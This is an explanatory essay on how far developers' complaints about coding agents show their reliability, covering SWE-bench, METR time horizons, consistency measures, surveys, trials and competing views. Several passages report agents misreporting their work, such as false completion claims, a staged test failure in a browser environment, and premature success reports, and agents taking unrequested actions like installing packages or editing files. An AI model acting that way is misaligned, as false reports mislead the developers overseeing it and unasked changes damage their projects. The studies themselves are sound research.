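# Software developers' skepticism of coding agents as evidence of how reliable the agents are

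## Coding agents, benchmark scores and evidence from developers

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task in many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor. An agent does more than autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines while a person types.

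As of late 2026, AI coding tools are an ordinary part of developers' work. The *Developer Survey 2026* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew about 31,000 responses. It found that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, though the most common answer about trust was that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. Agents score very high on standard programming benchmarks, but many developers who use them say the work is often almost right and takes a lot of effort to check. How much these complaints reveal about the agents depends on what the benchmarks measure, what developers can see, and what "reliable" means in each case.

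### One bug, from report to merge

A user of pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data, once reported that its function `.corr()` returned "values significantly higher than 1". The function computes correlations, which by definition lie between −1 and 1, so the result was wrong. Developers call such a report an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs to fix and features to build. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) use this bug to explain how open-source projects work. The example also shows where an agent would fit in.

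Suppose a developer hands the issue to an agent. The agent works in a loop. A language model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action, and the model receives the output before choosing again. An agent can have just a few tools. In the setup that the research group Epoch AI documents on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the model can run commands in a terminal, view files and edit them. With these tools, the agent would search for the code behind `.corr()`, read it, and write a short script that reproduces the fault. It would then edit the function to bring out-of-range values back into range, and run the script again along with the project's existing tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. When the agent stops, it writes a summary of what it did and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that others review before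 it is merged.

The pull request then goes to a maintainer, a developer who can accept or reject changes to the project. Reviewers read and test the change, checking its correctness, speed and fit with the project's style. In the real pandas case, the contributor's fix clipped the values to the range from −1 to 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Once the contributor has dealt with such comments, the maintainer merges the change and closes the issue. Some projects, though, merge changes without any review.

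### How a benchmark scores the same work

A test-based benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks in which automatic tests, rather than a maintainer, judge the submitted code. The score is the share of tasks for which the code passes the tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known one, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 open-source Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

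For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It gets credit only if its change makes all the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. A median of 51 tests per task check for such breakage.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks and was long the standard benchmark for coding agents. Ninety-three software developers screened the tasks for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests, with three developers reviewing each task. The screening was imperfect. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI has warned that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change.

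The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025, resolves about 60% of the Verified subset, and the leading models have since scored much higher. But an agent can pass the tests with an incomplete fix. In the pandas case, tests written for `.corr()` would pass even if the agent had not repaired the other functions that the reviewer asked about.

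A percentage also conceals how large the solved tasks were. The time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, expresses ability as a length of task instead: the longest task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length. In its simplest form the curve is

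P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. It gives 80% where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a newly hired contractor, so a maintainer who knows the code would need less time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to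 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Very long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities of public models were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

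### Four meanings of "reliable"

**Average success** is what a benchmark's headline score reports: the fraction of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. Researchers write it pass@1.

**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Of two agents that both average 50%, one might always solve the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Over three attempts, the steady agent solves 50% of tasks at least once and the same 50% every time, while the erratic agent solves 87.5% at least once and only 12.5% every time. A developer can learn which tasks to give the steady agent but has to check every result from the erratic one. The usual names for these measures are pass@k, for success in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, for success in all of them (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). In *Towards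 a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate a single consistency score by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent solves a task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, from 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports three runs of every task under each of 12 combinations of model and agent software. Of the task-and-setup pairs, 16.2% succeeded every time, 60.9% never succeeded, and 22.8% had mixed results. In *AgentLens* (2026), a deliberately chosen mid-range model attempted 32 scenarios five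 times each and was inconsistent on half of them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports scores that fall by a factor of two to three when an agent must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one.

This variation also affects benchmark scores. Single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 attempts, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs, according to a calculation cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Two developers who try the same agent on the same task and reach opposite opinions may both be describing it accurately.

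**Quality beyond the tests** means whether the code is fit to merge and maintain. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked but was unusable as it stood because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Passing the tests also does not guarantee that the code works. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to review changes that had passed, they rejected some because the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

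**Unnoticed failures** can do more harm than admitted ones, because the user can lose whatever they build on the faulty work, while an admitted failure wastes only one attempt. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user whose database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. Of 435 reports that the researchers sampled from real sessions, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents' work failed, since a report on good work can also overstate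 what the agent checked.

Other researchers have also found that agents report success on work that is incomplete or broken. In one of the 20,574 sessions studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent said that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, but the developer immediately hit an error about a missing database column. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of dependent tasks. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. Anthropic's published model assessments now include a score for false claims of completion, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

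An agent's average success rate can rise without a matching improvement in other aspects of its reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks for consistency, for stable performance when someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks, and for whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in these properties. Developers who complain that an agent's work is almost right and takes a lot of work to check are mostly complaining about these properties, so their complaint is consistent with an excellent benchmark score.

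### What evidence from developers can show

Practitioner evidence is what working developers report about agents in posts, interviews, surveys or code reviews. Trials that measure how long developers take to complete their work supplement these reports.

A forum post that includes the code or the log can prove that a failure happened, and a post can also describe a kind of failure that nobody has yet written a test for. Posts cannot show how often a failure occurs, because readers do not know how many uneventful sessions went unreported, and people who had a striking success or disaster have more reason to write.

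Interviews let a researcher ask what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the fault was found. They suit case studies, which *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) defines as inquiries into one or a few instances in their real setting. Interviews are good for finding out how something goes wrong, but a dozen are too few to estimate how often it does.

Surveys yield percentages, but these describe opinions and remembered experience. Sampling is a persistent problem, and *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017) grew partly out of an effort to work out what a representative sample of software professionals would be. Nobody has a list of all developers to sample from, so even a survey of thirty thousand relies on volunteers, who may not represent developers as a whole. Respondents who say that agents save time are also estimating, usually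 without having timed anything.

Blind code review keeps reviewers' opinions of AI from affecting their judgment. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave them 296 pull requests from agents and 47 human changes that the projects had once merged, without saying which were which. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, which shows how much a verdict depends on the reviewer. METR therefore reports agents' results relative to that figure, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. The method can show whether code meets a project's standards, but not whether an agent would have fixed its code if asked, because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback. The maintainers also worked on old issues without the automatic checks they normally have.

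Randomized trials are the best way to measure how AI affects working time. Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or without it. The two groups of tasks should therefore differ, on average, only in whether AI was allowed. The result is the percentage change in average task time from working without AI to working with it, so +20% means that tasks took 20% longer with AI.

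Even so, a trial covers only the people and tasks that enter it. When METR (2026) ran a second trial, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so this selection effect probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Time saved is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because a developer may gain time overall from an agent that often fails, provided that the failures are easy to spot.

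### Three views of the complaints

One view is that developers' complaints reveal real failures that benchmarks miss, because developers have to work with the code after it passes the tests. Another is that the complaints are about outdated models, or about agents that their users set up and instructed badly. A third is that developers' impressions can be wrong in either direction, so neither praise nor complaints are reliable evidence. In Becker and colleagues' trial, for example, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

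## The view that developers' complaints reveal what benchmarks miss

Skeptics of coding agents seldom dispute the benchmark scores, but they argue that the tests check only part of a developer's job and that agents do worse at the rest. The untested part includes writing code that fits the project, that colleagues can follow, and that someone can still change a year later. On this view, developers' complaints are the best evidence of how well agents do this work, because developers see it every day.

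Some of the critics build these tools themselves. Mims (2026), in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming*, reports that two engineers who built the core of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, are warning about bad and even dangerous code. One of them, Mario Zechner, is happy to see people use agents for side projects, but in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026) he objects to using them unchecked on software that people depend on.

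### Six kinds of complaint

Some complaints are about work that looks right but is wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex which code change had introduced a user interface bug. Codex gave several answers that could not be correct, then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed by writing a test. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu could not reproduce this by hand. Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. A benchmark would mark this answer wrong just as it would an obviously silly one, even though the convincing answer does a developer far more harm.

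Agents also write more code than a task needs. A developer quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) said that an agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries". Zechner thinks this happens because an agent has to search a codebase for code it can reuse, and the larger the codebase, the more it misses. It then writes a second version of something that already exists. The tests pass because both versions work, but somebody then has to maintain both.

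Many developers now write down a project's conventions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The developer in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) wrote such a file before starting each module and found that Claude Code often didn't read it. The agent also tended to look for the smallest patch that would pass the current tests when the design needed rethinking. The developer admits to not having put a file at every level of the codebase, and says that with supervision the agent does decent work much faster than a person.

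Agents lose track of instructions during long jobs. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Luu's agents broke the rules in AGENTS.md about once every few agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. After Luu added a line telling them to reread the file after each compaction, the rate fell to about once every 100 agent-days. Luu says the drop could be a coincidence, and that the line no longer seems necessary.

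Developers also complain that agents do things nobody asked for. Huang and colleagues watched 13 professionals at work, and eight of them said that agents might create extra files, rewrite whole sections of code or install packages the project didn't need. One participant was editing a file when the agent changed it. Luu relays an account from Dennis Snell, a developer who left Codex working on what he expected to be a small task. A few days later, Codex estimated the cost of its work at $60 million at normal prices, then gave a figure of $200,000 when he asked again.

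The last complaint comes from colleagues, who end up doing the checking. Simon Højberg, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reviewers who realise that they are "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last". They find unused new functions, libraries that do not exist and code that won't compile, all submitted by someone who had only skimmed it. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Glyph blames the products. Glyph argues that a serious tool would make users record how they had checked each part of the output, whereas coding assistants leave the checking to code review and so encourage authors to skip it.

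The pressure on reviewers may be widespread. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

Some complaints about agents are not about reliability. In *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, Brennan (2026) says that the tools are getting good and produce decent results, but he objects that they take over the part of the job he enjoys. Counting posts like his as reports of failure will make agents look less reliable than they are.

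### How small errors accumulate

Zechner mainly argues that an agent's small mistakes become harmful when hundreds of them accumulate. A useless method or a duplicated function does little harm by itself, and people write them too. But people usually learn from a mistake after making it a few times, while an agent, at least without customization, will repeat it indefinitely. People also work slowly, so one programmer can add only so many errors to a codebase in a day, and when the mess becomes painful enough, someone cleans it up.

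A group of agents can produce tens of thousands of lines of code in a day, and if nobody reads them, the mess builds up unnoticed. The developers find out when they want to add a feature and can't because of how the code is structured. By then they can't rely on their tests either, because agents wrote those too. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, says the tests that language models write are just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." Zechner thinks two people with agents can create as much complexity within weeks as large companies do in years.

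SWE-bench cannot detect this kind of decline. Each of its tasks starts from a codebase that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. An agent could solve every task and still leave behind code that makes the next change harder.

The evidence that this happens often is thin, and Zechner calls his own observations anecdotal. He points to buggier products and to talk among developers at companies that have "agentically coded themselves into a corner". Willison (2026) quotes a scene by Florian Herrengt about such a team, which is asking AI to fix the same bug for the fourth time. The person who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks Claude, and nobody in the room can tell whether the answer is true. Herrengt writes the scene in the second person, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't document a particular case.

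### 3,100 documents about code review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied these arguments in bulk for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected 38,709 documents, made up of 31,079 threads from 43 Reddit forums and 7,630 web articles. To keep the articles balanced, they paired each search query with its opposite, such as how AI is changing code review and why it has not. They used a language model to remove documents that weren't really about code review. From the rest, they kept the about 9,100 documents dated 2025 or 2026 and drew a random sample of 3,100.

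Three instances of a language model labelled the claims in each document. One had a neutral prompt, one was told to look for ways that agents weaken review, and one was told to look for ways that they strengthen it. Every label came with a word-for-word quotation that a person could check. This produced 4,838 labels from 2,669 of the documents. The researchers then turned the labels, largely by hand, into a causal diagram with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

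In the diagram, most of the problems start with the amount of code agents produce. They write it faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim, or get tired and stop caring, and miss more faults. Reviewers also relax when code looks professional and approve it sooner. No person formed the intention behind the code, so reviewers can't ask its author what it was meant to do and have to work that out from the code. Shallow reviews leave the team with a poorer understanding of its software, which makes the next review harder. Reviewers who treat agents' code with suspicion catch more errors but take longer.

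Although the diagram includes most of the mechanisms that skeptics describe, Agarwal and colleagues argue that whether agents damage software depends on how expert a team's reviewers are and how the team decides which changes need close attention. Their data from GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, suggest that teams adapt. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 14%, about the same as for code written by people.

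The diagram can't show how common any of these problems is. It maps what people argue in public posts, some of which may be AI-written, and it overrepresents early adopters and vendors. Agarwal and colleagues offer the diagram as a theory for others to test.

One step in the skeptics' argument has already been partly tested. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 codebases before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the skeptics would predict, but the same happened among 228 developers in codebases with no agent activity. Reviewers may well be getting less thorough, but a wider trend explains this better than the arrival of agents in a particular project. Testing improved slightly where agents had arrived.

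### Professionals who like agents and still report failures

Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. They watched 13 work for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed another 99. They wanted to know whether experienced developers "vibe code", meaning accept what the agent writes without looking closely at it.

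The study found that professionals keep agents under tight control. Nine of the 13 participants observed, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't always read the code but watched the agent's decisions and checked that the program behaved properly. Two participants had plans of more than 70 steps, yet neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

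The respondents also described which tasks they would and wouldn't give to an agent, and Huang and colleagues coded their answers. Because nobody rated a complete list of tasks, the counts below show only how many respondents mentioned each kind.

| Kind of task | Called suitable | Called unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
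| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Usable code at the first attempt, without changes or checks | 5 | 23 |

The row on existing code is the most surprising, because agents do well on SWE-bench, which consists entirely of changes to existing projects. The discrepancy may be partly because the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for duplicating a function or ignoring a convention. The agents of 2025 were also weaker than today's, and Huang and colleagues say improvements since their study may have changed which tasks are suitable.

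Most participants still enjoyed working with agents. Survey respondents rated the experience, compared with working without agents, at an average of 5.11 out of 6, and all 13 observed developers were positive too. The survey average is probably too high for developers in general, because the researchers deliberately invited people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the 4,141 they contacted responded. But the same selection makes the complaints more credible, because these enthusiasts had no obvious wish to see agents fail and still described many of the same problems as the skeptics. One of the 13 observed developers also said an agent had helped him finish a migration in three days that he would have expected to take two weeks, and he didn't think his team had found any bugs in it since.

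### The cost of "almost right"

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) is more optimistic about agents than ever but agrees with the skeptics that the hard part of the job has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that writing code was never the slow part and that code that is plausible enough is extremely hard to debug. Simple arithmetic shows that an agent can succeed most of the time and still save nothing.

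Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails and the developer notices, the failure costs another 100 minutes, perhaps 40 spent trying to rescue the agent's attempt and 60 spent doing the task by hand. With a success rate of p, the average time per task is

20 + (1 − p) × 100 minutes.

This equals 60 minutes when p is 0.6, so the agent has to succeed 60% of the time to break even. If review were harder and the first step took 40 minutes, the break-even rate would rise to 80%.

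Now take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If the developer catches every failure, the average is 40 minutes and the agent saves a third of the time. But suppose half the failures slip through review, and each costs 300 minutes later, when a user reports the bug and someone has to track it down. The average becomes

20 + (0.1 × 100) + (0.1 × 300) = 60 minutes,

and the saving is gone. The unnoticed failures affect one task in ten and account for half of the total time. Reviewing less doesn't help either. If the developer halves the first step to 10 minutes and every failure slips through, the average rises to 70.

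These numbers are only illustrative, and the result changes quickly as agents improve. At 95% success, with review still missing half the failures, the average falls to 30 minutes. But a benchmark measures only the success rate, not how long the review takes, how many failures it misses or how much time those failures take up later.

Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposes a similar formula for a user who keeps trying until the output is right:

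(W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

In Glyph's formula, (W + I + C + E) / (P × H), W is the time to write a prompt, I the time the model takes to run, C the time to check the result, and E the price of the run converted into working time. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the time the task would take by hand. If the result is above 1, the tool takes more time than it saves. In an example that Glyph made deliberately generous to AI, each attempt at a 45-minute task takes about 11 minutes. The result is 0.49 if one in two attempts works, 0.98 if one in four does, and 1.22 if one in five does.

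Glyph expects people to guess too low for C and too high for P, because successes are more memorable than failures. A user who finishes a four-hour task with a ten-minute prompt may forget the six hours of failed prompts before it. The formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of working. Agents often fail the same task on every attempt, and a user who keeps retrying such a task will lose more time than the formula predicts.

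Luu's experience shows that even a very unreliable agent can save time. Luu finds agents terrible at data analysis. A colleague's agent reported that a task was using 514% of the available resources. Yet Luu used agents for an analysis that would once have taken about two days, and got an acceptable result with about five minutes of personal attention. Every part that Luu looked at and hadn't already corrected was wrong. The method worked because an expert could spot and correct the errors quickly. In the first example above, an agent would save time at any success rate if the developer noticed every failure and could fix it in less than 40 minutes.

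### Failures without a denominator

The obvious reply to the skeptics is that a list of failures doesn't show how many sessions there were in total. If developers ran a million agent sessions a day and one in ten thousand went badly wrong, there would be a hundred horror stories a day about a tool that almost always worked. A much worse tool could produce the same number if fewer people used it or fewer posted about their failures.

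Skeptics can answer that they don't need a failure rate to show that benchmarks miss something. One well-documented case is enough, and maintainers in METR's study did reject code that had passed its tests. This answer is sound, but it shows only that benchmarks miss some failures, which may be too rare to matter.

Another answer is that benchmarks test a different mix of tasks from the one a particular developer works on. Luu argues that a summary score would be useful only if the two matched. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 detected false information 95% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT models ranked far below it. But in real debugging, Luu and a handful of acquaintances found that Opus made up bad explanations much more often than GPT-5.5. Luu doesn't know why and suggests several possibilities, including bad luck and poor use of Opus. Their experience gives a developer a reason to distrust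 the benchmark's ranking, but the group is too small to establish a different one.

Some skeptics have tried to supply the missing numbers themselves. Luu's estimate of broken rules per agent-day is a rough example. Judge went further in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025). He was an early fan of AI coding but began to doubt his own impressions after reading about Becker and colleagues' trial. For six weeks, he flipped a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. AI made him slower by a median of 21%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data just to tell whether AI helped or hurt. He could rule out only a very large gain, such as working twice as fast.

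Judge also charted software releases. He argued that if AI had made so many developers so productive, there should have been a flood of new apps, games and websites, but the charts were flat. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. Judge's charts are therefore weak evidence about the agents that came afterwards.

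Zechner's argument suggests another objection to demanding a failure rate, which is that a rate per task counts each task separately. If small faults build up in a codebase, the damage depends on how many remain and how they interact. To measure that, someone would have to follow comparable projects for months, some built mostly by agents and some by people, and record how long each new change took. Zechner offers no such comparison. For now, he advises developers to give agents narrow, low-stakes tasks whose results the agents can check themselves, and to generate no more code in a day than they can review.

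## The view that the complaints are out of date or come from poor use

Many developers who get good results from agents accept that the skeptics' stories are true but blame old models or poor use. They add that developers' behaviour is better evidence than their opinions, and some question the skeptics' motives. These arguments don't depend on one another.

Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the cloud hosting company Fly.io, made the best-known version of this case in a June 2025 essay, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Willison (2025) quotes its main passages. Ptacek wrote that talented people were, "out of spite", doing work that language models already did better. He said that reading other people's code had always been part of the job, so anyone who couldn't cope with a model's dull, repetitive code had a "skills issue". He also acknowledges limits in passages quoted in Ludicity's rebuttal,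 *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, where he says that there are plenty of things he can't trust a model with and that no model has access to his company's live systems. He describes one success there, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o found a storage fault in a set of logs within seconds, but that is a different job from changing a codebase.

### Models change faster than opinions

Ptacek wrote that anyone who had tried and failed to code with a language model six months earlier was not working the way serious users now did. A developer may try an agent, have a bad week and repeat the resulting opinion for a year, while AI companies replace the model several times. The length of tasks that agents can complete has also grown so fast that a year-old failure is weak evidence about a current model.

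The best support comes from developers who publicly changed their minds, because the same person judged both the older and the newer agents. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents had been little help with nanochat, his 8,000-line program for building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for synchronising eight graphics processors, and the agents kept trying to make him use the standard one. They also bloated the code and used outdated functions. He said he could clean up the result, but it was "not net useful". The best model he used was GPT-5 Pro, which he consulted by pasting in all his code.

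By December he had reversed his position. In a post reproduced by the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman (2026), he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and that failing to get the available boost felt like a "skill issue". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he was writing about 80% of his code by hand in November and leaving about 80% to agents in December. He credited Claude and Codex in particular. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) summarizes a later post in which he wrote that coding agents basically started working that December.

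Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, made a similar change. In mid-2025, when he was using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, he advised against agents. Models left alone with a nontrivial goal tended to write fragile, needlessly large code, so he moved code by hand between his terminal and the chat window. He promised to be "the first to switch" once agents did superb work.

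In January 2026 Sanfilippo described four jobs he had done with Claude Code in hours instead of weeks. The agent added support for international text to one of his libraries and tracked down timing bugs in Redis's tests. It took five minutes to write a 700-line C library for running a language model. It took about 20 minutes to reproduce, from his design document, changes he had already made to Redis.

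Willison (2026) dates the turning point to November 2025. He points to Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, whose GitHub activity was light for most of 2025 and much heavier from December to February.

If these developers are right about when agents improved, much of the careful research on agents covers tools that worked far less well. A rigorous study can easily take longer than a model stays current, and Becker and colleagues' trial and Huang and colleagues' observations both came before the change.

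But old praise becomes outdated too. If agents only started working in December 2025, people who called them indispensable that June were either wrong or using them for easier work. Ludicity asked why enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same six months before Ptacek's essay. The turnover argument can become impossible to refute, because a failure may be too old to count by the time someone has documented it carefully. Retrying the failed task on the new model would be the fair way to settle the matter. Sanfilippo came close to this test with his Redis changes, although he had already done the design work himself.

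A newer model is also not always better for its users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Anthropic fell behind its rivals in practical quality for a time. The company's revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, so many customers evidently found its models worth paying for.

### Skill and setup

Sanfilippo was advising against agents in mid-2025. That June, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, announced that he mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off", as he recalls in *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025). Two expert programmers had reached opposite conclusions about tools of the same generation, so something other than the model must explain part of the difference.

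Sanfilippo's advice from that period shows what skilled use can involve. He gave the model the relevant code and everything he knew about the problem, including which solutions looked good but weren't, which were promising, what conditions the program always had to meet, and what style he wanted. When he needed tests for a Redis feature too new for models to know about, he added its documentation, and the model could then use the feature expertly. In 2026 he still thought results depended on the programmer's ability to picture the problem clearly and describe it. He also thought they depended on the type of program, and that models did best on self-contained work that is easy to express as text.

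Luu gives a more direct example of technique making a difference. Luu recommends having agents do fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that break it. A skeptic tried this with Claude and found "several classes of bugs that are worth fixing". Others who adopted the approach found bugs that agents had missed when told only to look for bugs or to "test more". Luu had the advantage of ten years at a company whose testing methods happen to suit language models.

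Sometimes people who disagree about AI have been using very different products. Willison cites Karpathy's observation that ChatGPT's free voice mode answers simple questions badly, while OpenAI's best paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring an entire codebase. The voice mode runs on a much older model, which many people don't realise. When moi2388 complained on the forum Hacker News in August 2025 that models wrote "a huge mess of spaghetti code", another user replied that the two of them seemed to live in different worlds and asked which model moi2388 meant.

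But some accusations of poor use are really disagreements about standards. In an *Ask HN* thread in May 2025, bjackman described an agent that added irrelevant comments, missed a function when reorganising a file and had to be "babysat all the time". Enthusiastic friends replied that "your standards are too high". The friends cared less about these faults, but they hadn't found a mistake in how bjackman used the agent.

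The charge that skeptics haven't seriously tried agents is also wrong in some cases. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* is by a developer who had AI write nearly all of several medium-sized projects, studied the results, and remained deeply worried, though the post's worries aren't technical. Karpathy wasn't a novice in October 2025 either. Even then, agents had helped him with a routine report and with rewriting a component in Rust, a language he was still learning. They could help with the rewrite because he had a working version and tests to compare it with. Part of what people call skill with agents is knowing which tasks to give them.

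The skill argument also partly supports the skeptics. Sanfilippo tells newcomers to test agents through weeks of work and, if that fails, to try again every few months. A developer whom Ludicity consulted gave similar advice: "You should be ready to try repeatedly." Most users don't have an expert's technique, so if an agent works well only with that technique, their complaints accurately describe what the agent does for them.

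### What developers do

Developers' choices may be better evidence than their words, because they lose nothing by complaining about a tool but do lose something by giving it up. Karpathy says he can hardly imagine going back to coding by hand. Some participants in METR's second trial wouldn't work without AI, and in surveys, daily users report more trust. According to METR, Claude Code was writing about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub by February 2026, about a year after its launch.

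Developers' use of coding agents is weaker evidence that the agents are reliable when it isn't voluntary. Ptacek himself wrote that technology executives were requiring the use of language models, and called this bad strategy. Glyph argues in *Programming Isn't Special* that programmers are using AI even though it makes them miserable.

Even voluntary use shows only that an agent helps the person who chose it on balance, and an unreliable agent can do that. If colleagues have to review the code and someone else has to maintain it, the user can save time while the team loses it. Adoption is therefore good evidence that agents are useful, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable.

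### Anthropic's 90%

In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for selling its shares to the public, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported. In the three months to the end of September, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so the figures are probably accurate as counts.

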